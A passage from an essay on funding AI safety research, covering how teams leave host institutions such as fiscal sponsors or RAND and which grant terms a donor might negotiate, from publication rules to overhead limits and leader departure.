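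### Teams that leave their hosts

A team can also start inside an institution and leave once it has staff, a reputation and other donors, as METR did.

If a new team joined a fiscal sponsor, started after three months instead of 12, and paid a fee of 10% of its budget, it would deliver 26.9 researcher-years on the donor's questions over three years, compared with 21.7 for a group that started alone. If it then spent $1.45 million on separating, the amount Open Philanthropy granted for the Centre for Effective Altruism's exit from Effective Ventures, the total would fall to 22.9, erasing most of the gain. A small team would probably pay much less than that, and it could stay with the sponsor longer to spread the cost over more years.

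In the 1950s, a RAND division trained crews for the Air Force's new air defense network and wrote the network's software. The division outgrew the rest of RAND, which spun it off in 1957 as a separate nonprofit, the System Development Corporation. It had a paying client from its first day, so it didn't need a donor to get started. It became a commercial company in 1969, and the computer maker Burroughs bought it in about 1980. The proceeds went to a charitable foundation, which funded some of the artificial intelligence research of the 1980s.

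Few AI safety teams would leave with a contract that size. Their riskiest period comes just after separation, when the old host has stopped paying for accountants and lawyers and new funders are still deciding. A donor can help by promising a year of running costs before the team announces it is leaving.

The host may resist, because it loses its best people and the overhead their grants paid. If the terms of the original gift don't cover separation, the host can usually keep the unspent money, the name and the software. Founders who expect to leave should agree with the host on who keeps each of these while they are still on good terms.

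### Terms worth negotiating

A safety donor that attached conditions to a grant to RAND would be doing what some foundations and other private funders already do. These funders set performance targets or limit how RAND may spend the money, and they can take it back or cancel their promise if RAND doesn't comply. At the end of September 2025, RAND had $20.4 million of such grants that it could not yet count as income, up from $11.7 million a year earlier.

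| Term | A reasonable request | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A named program, with 90% of the budget spent on it | The field moves and the program can't follow |
| Publication | Results out within six months of completion, whatever they show | A company or agency that supplied data may still object |
| Named staff | The leader works on the project at least half-time | The leader leaves |
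| End date | Three years, with a decision on renewal a year before the end | Staff start looking for other jobs in the second year |
| Disclosure | Both sides publish the amount, dates and purpose | Critics find the grant sooner |
| Other money | A yearly account of what the host spends on the subject from its own funds | The host may have no reliable figure |
| Separation | Who keeps the name, data, software and unspent money | The host may fear that the donor is planning a split |

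The request about other money is meant to keep the gift from displacing what RAND already spends on AI. Congress writes a similar rule into some education grants, which must add to what states and school districts spend, not replace it. Under such a rule, RAND would have to keep spending as much of its own discretionary money on AI as it did before the gift. The donor would have to ask for that amount before giving anything.

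A promise to release finished reports doesn't cover studies that researchers abandon, so a donor could also ask for a yearly list of the studies the program started, finished and abandoned, with a sentence on why it abandoned each one. The list would take little work to produce, and falsifying it would be embarrassing if discovered. Independent groups could publish one too.

American tax law puts extra rules on private foundations that give money to individuals, and a grant to a charity can fall under them if the foundation picks the person who will benefit. Grant terms about named staff are therefore safer when they leave the appointment to the recipient and let the donor review the grant if the recipient appoints someone else.

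The right end date for a gift depends on how long the problem will last. Some RAND donors have given money in perpetuity. The endowment for its Tang Chair in China Policy Studies is $3 million, according to RAND's accounts. If RAND drew 5% a year, about the rate it draws from funds set aside by its own board, the chair would get $150,000, or two-fifths of the yearly cost of a researcher at $360,000. Spending the $3 million outright would buy more than eight researcher-years, which the endowment would take 20 years to match. An endowment makes sense for China policy, which RAND will still be studying in 20 years, but a donor who thinks the main decisions about AI will come within five years should spend the money now.

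Some large foundations limit what they pay for overhead to 10% or 15% of research costs. RAND's spending on management and fundraising in fiscal 2025 equaled 26% of its research spending, so a 15% limit would leave it to find another 11 cents for every research dollar. RAND would probably take that from its flexible money, which also pays for AI work that no client has ordered. A donor that bargains down overhead on its own project might therefore lose some of that work.

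Some donors also get a formal advisory role. Three members of RAND's advisory board for Global and Emerging Risks hold posts at foundations, according to a list RAND published in May 2026. A safety donor could ask for a seat. But a written purpose in the grant gives the donor more reliable influence over what is studied, and is easier to defend if a reporter asks about it.

A leader's departure is the hardest event to write terms for, because the donor may have been paying mainly for that person. A donor that can stop all payments when the leader goes puts the remaining staff at risk and may in effect choose the successor. A milder clause would require the host to tell the donor within a month, protect the current year's money, and let the donor decide about later years after meeting the successor. Open Philanthropy reached much the same result at CSET. In its published descriptions of the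 discretionary gifts to RAND, it doesn't state who would control any unspent money if Matheny left.
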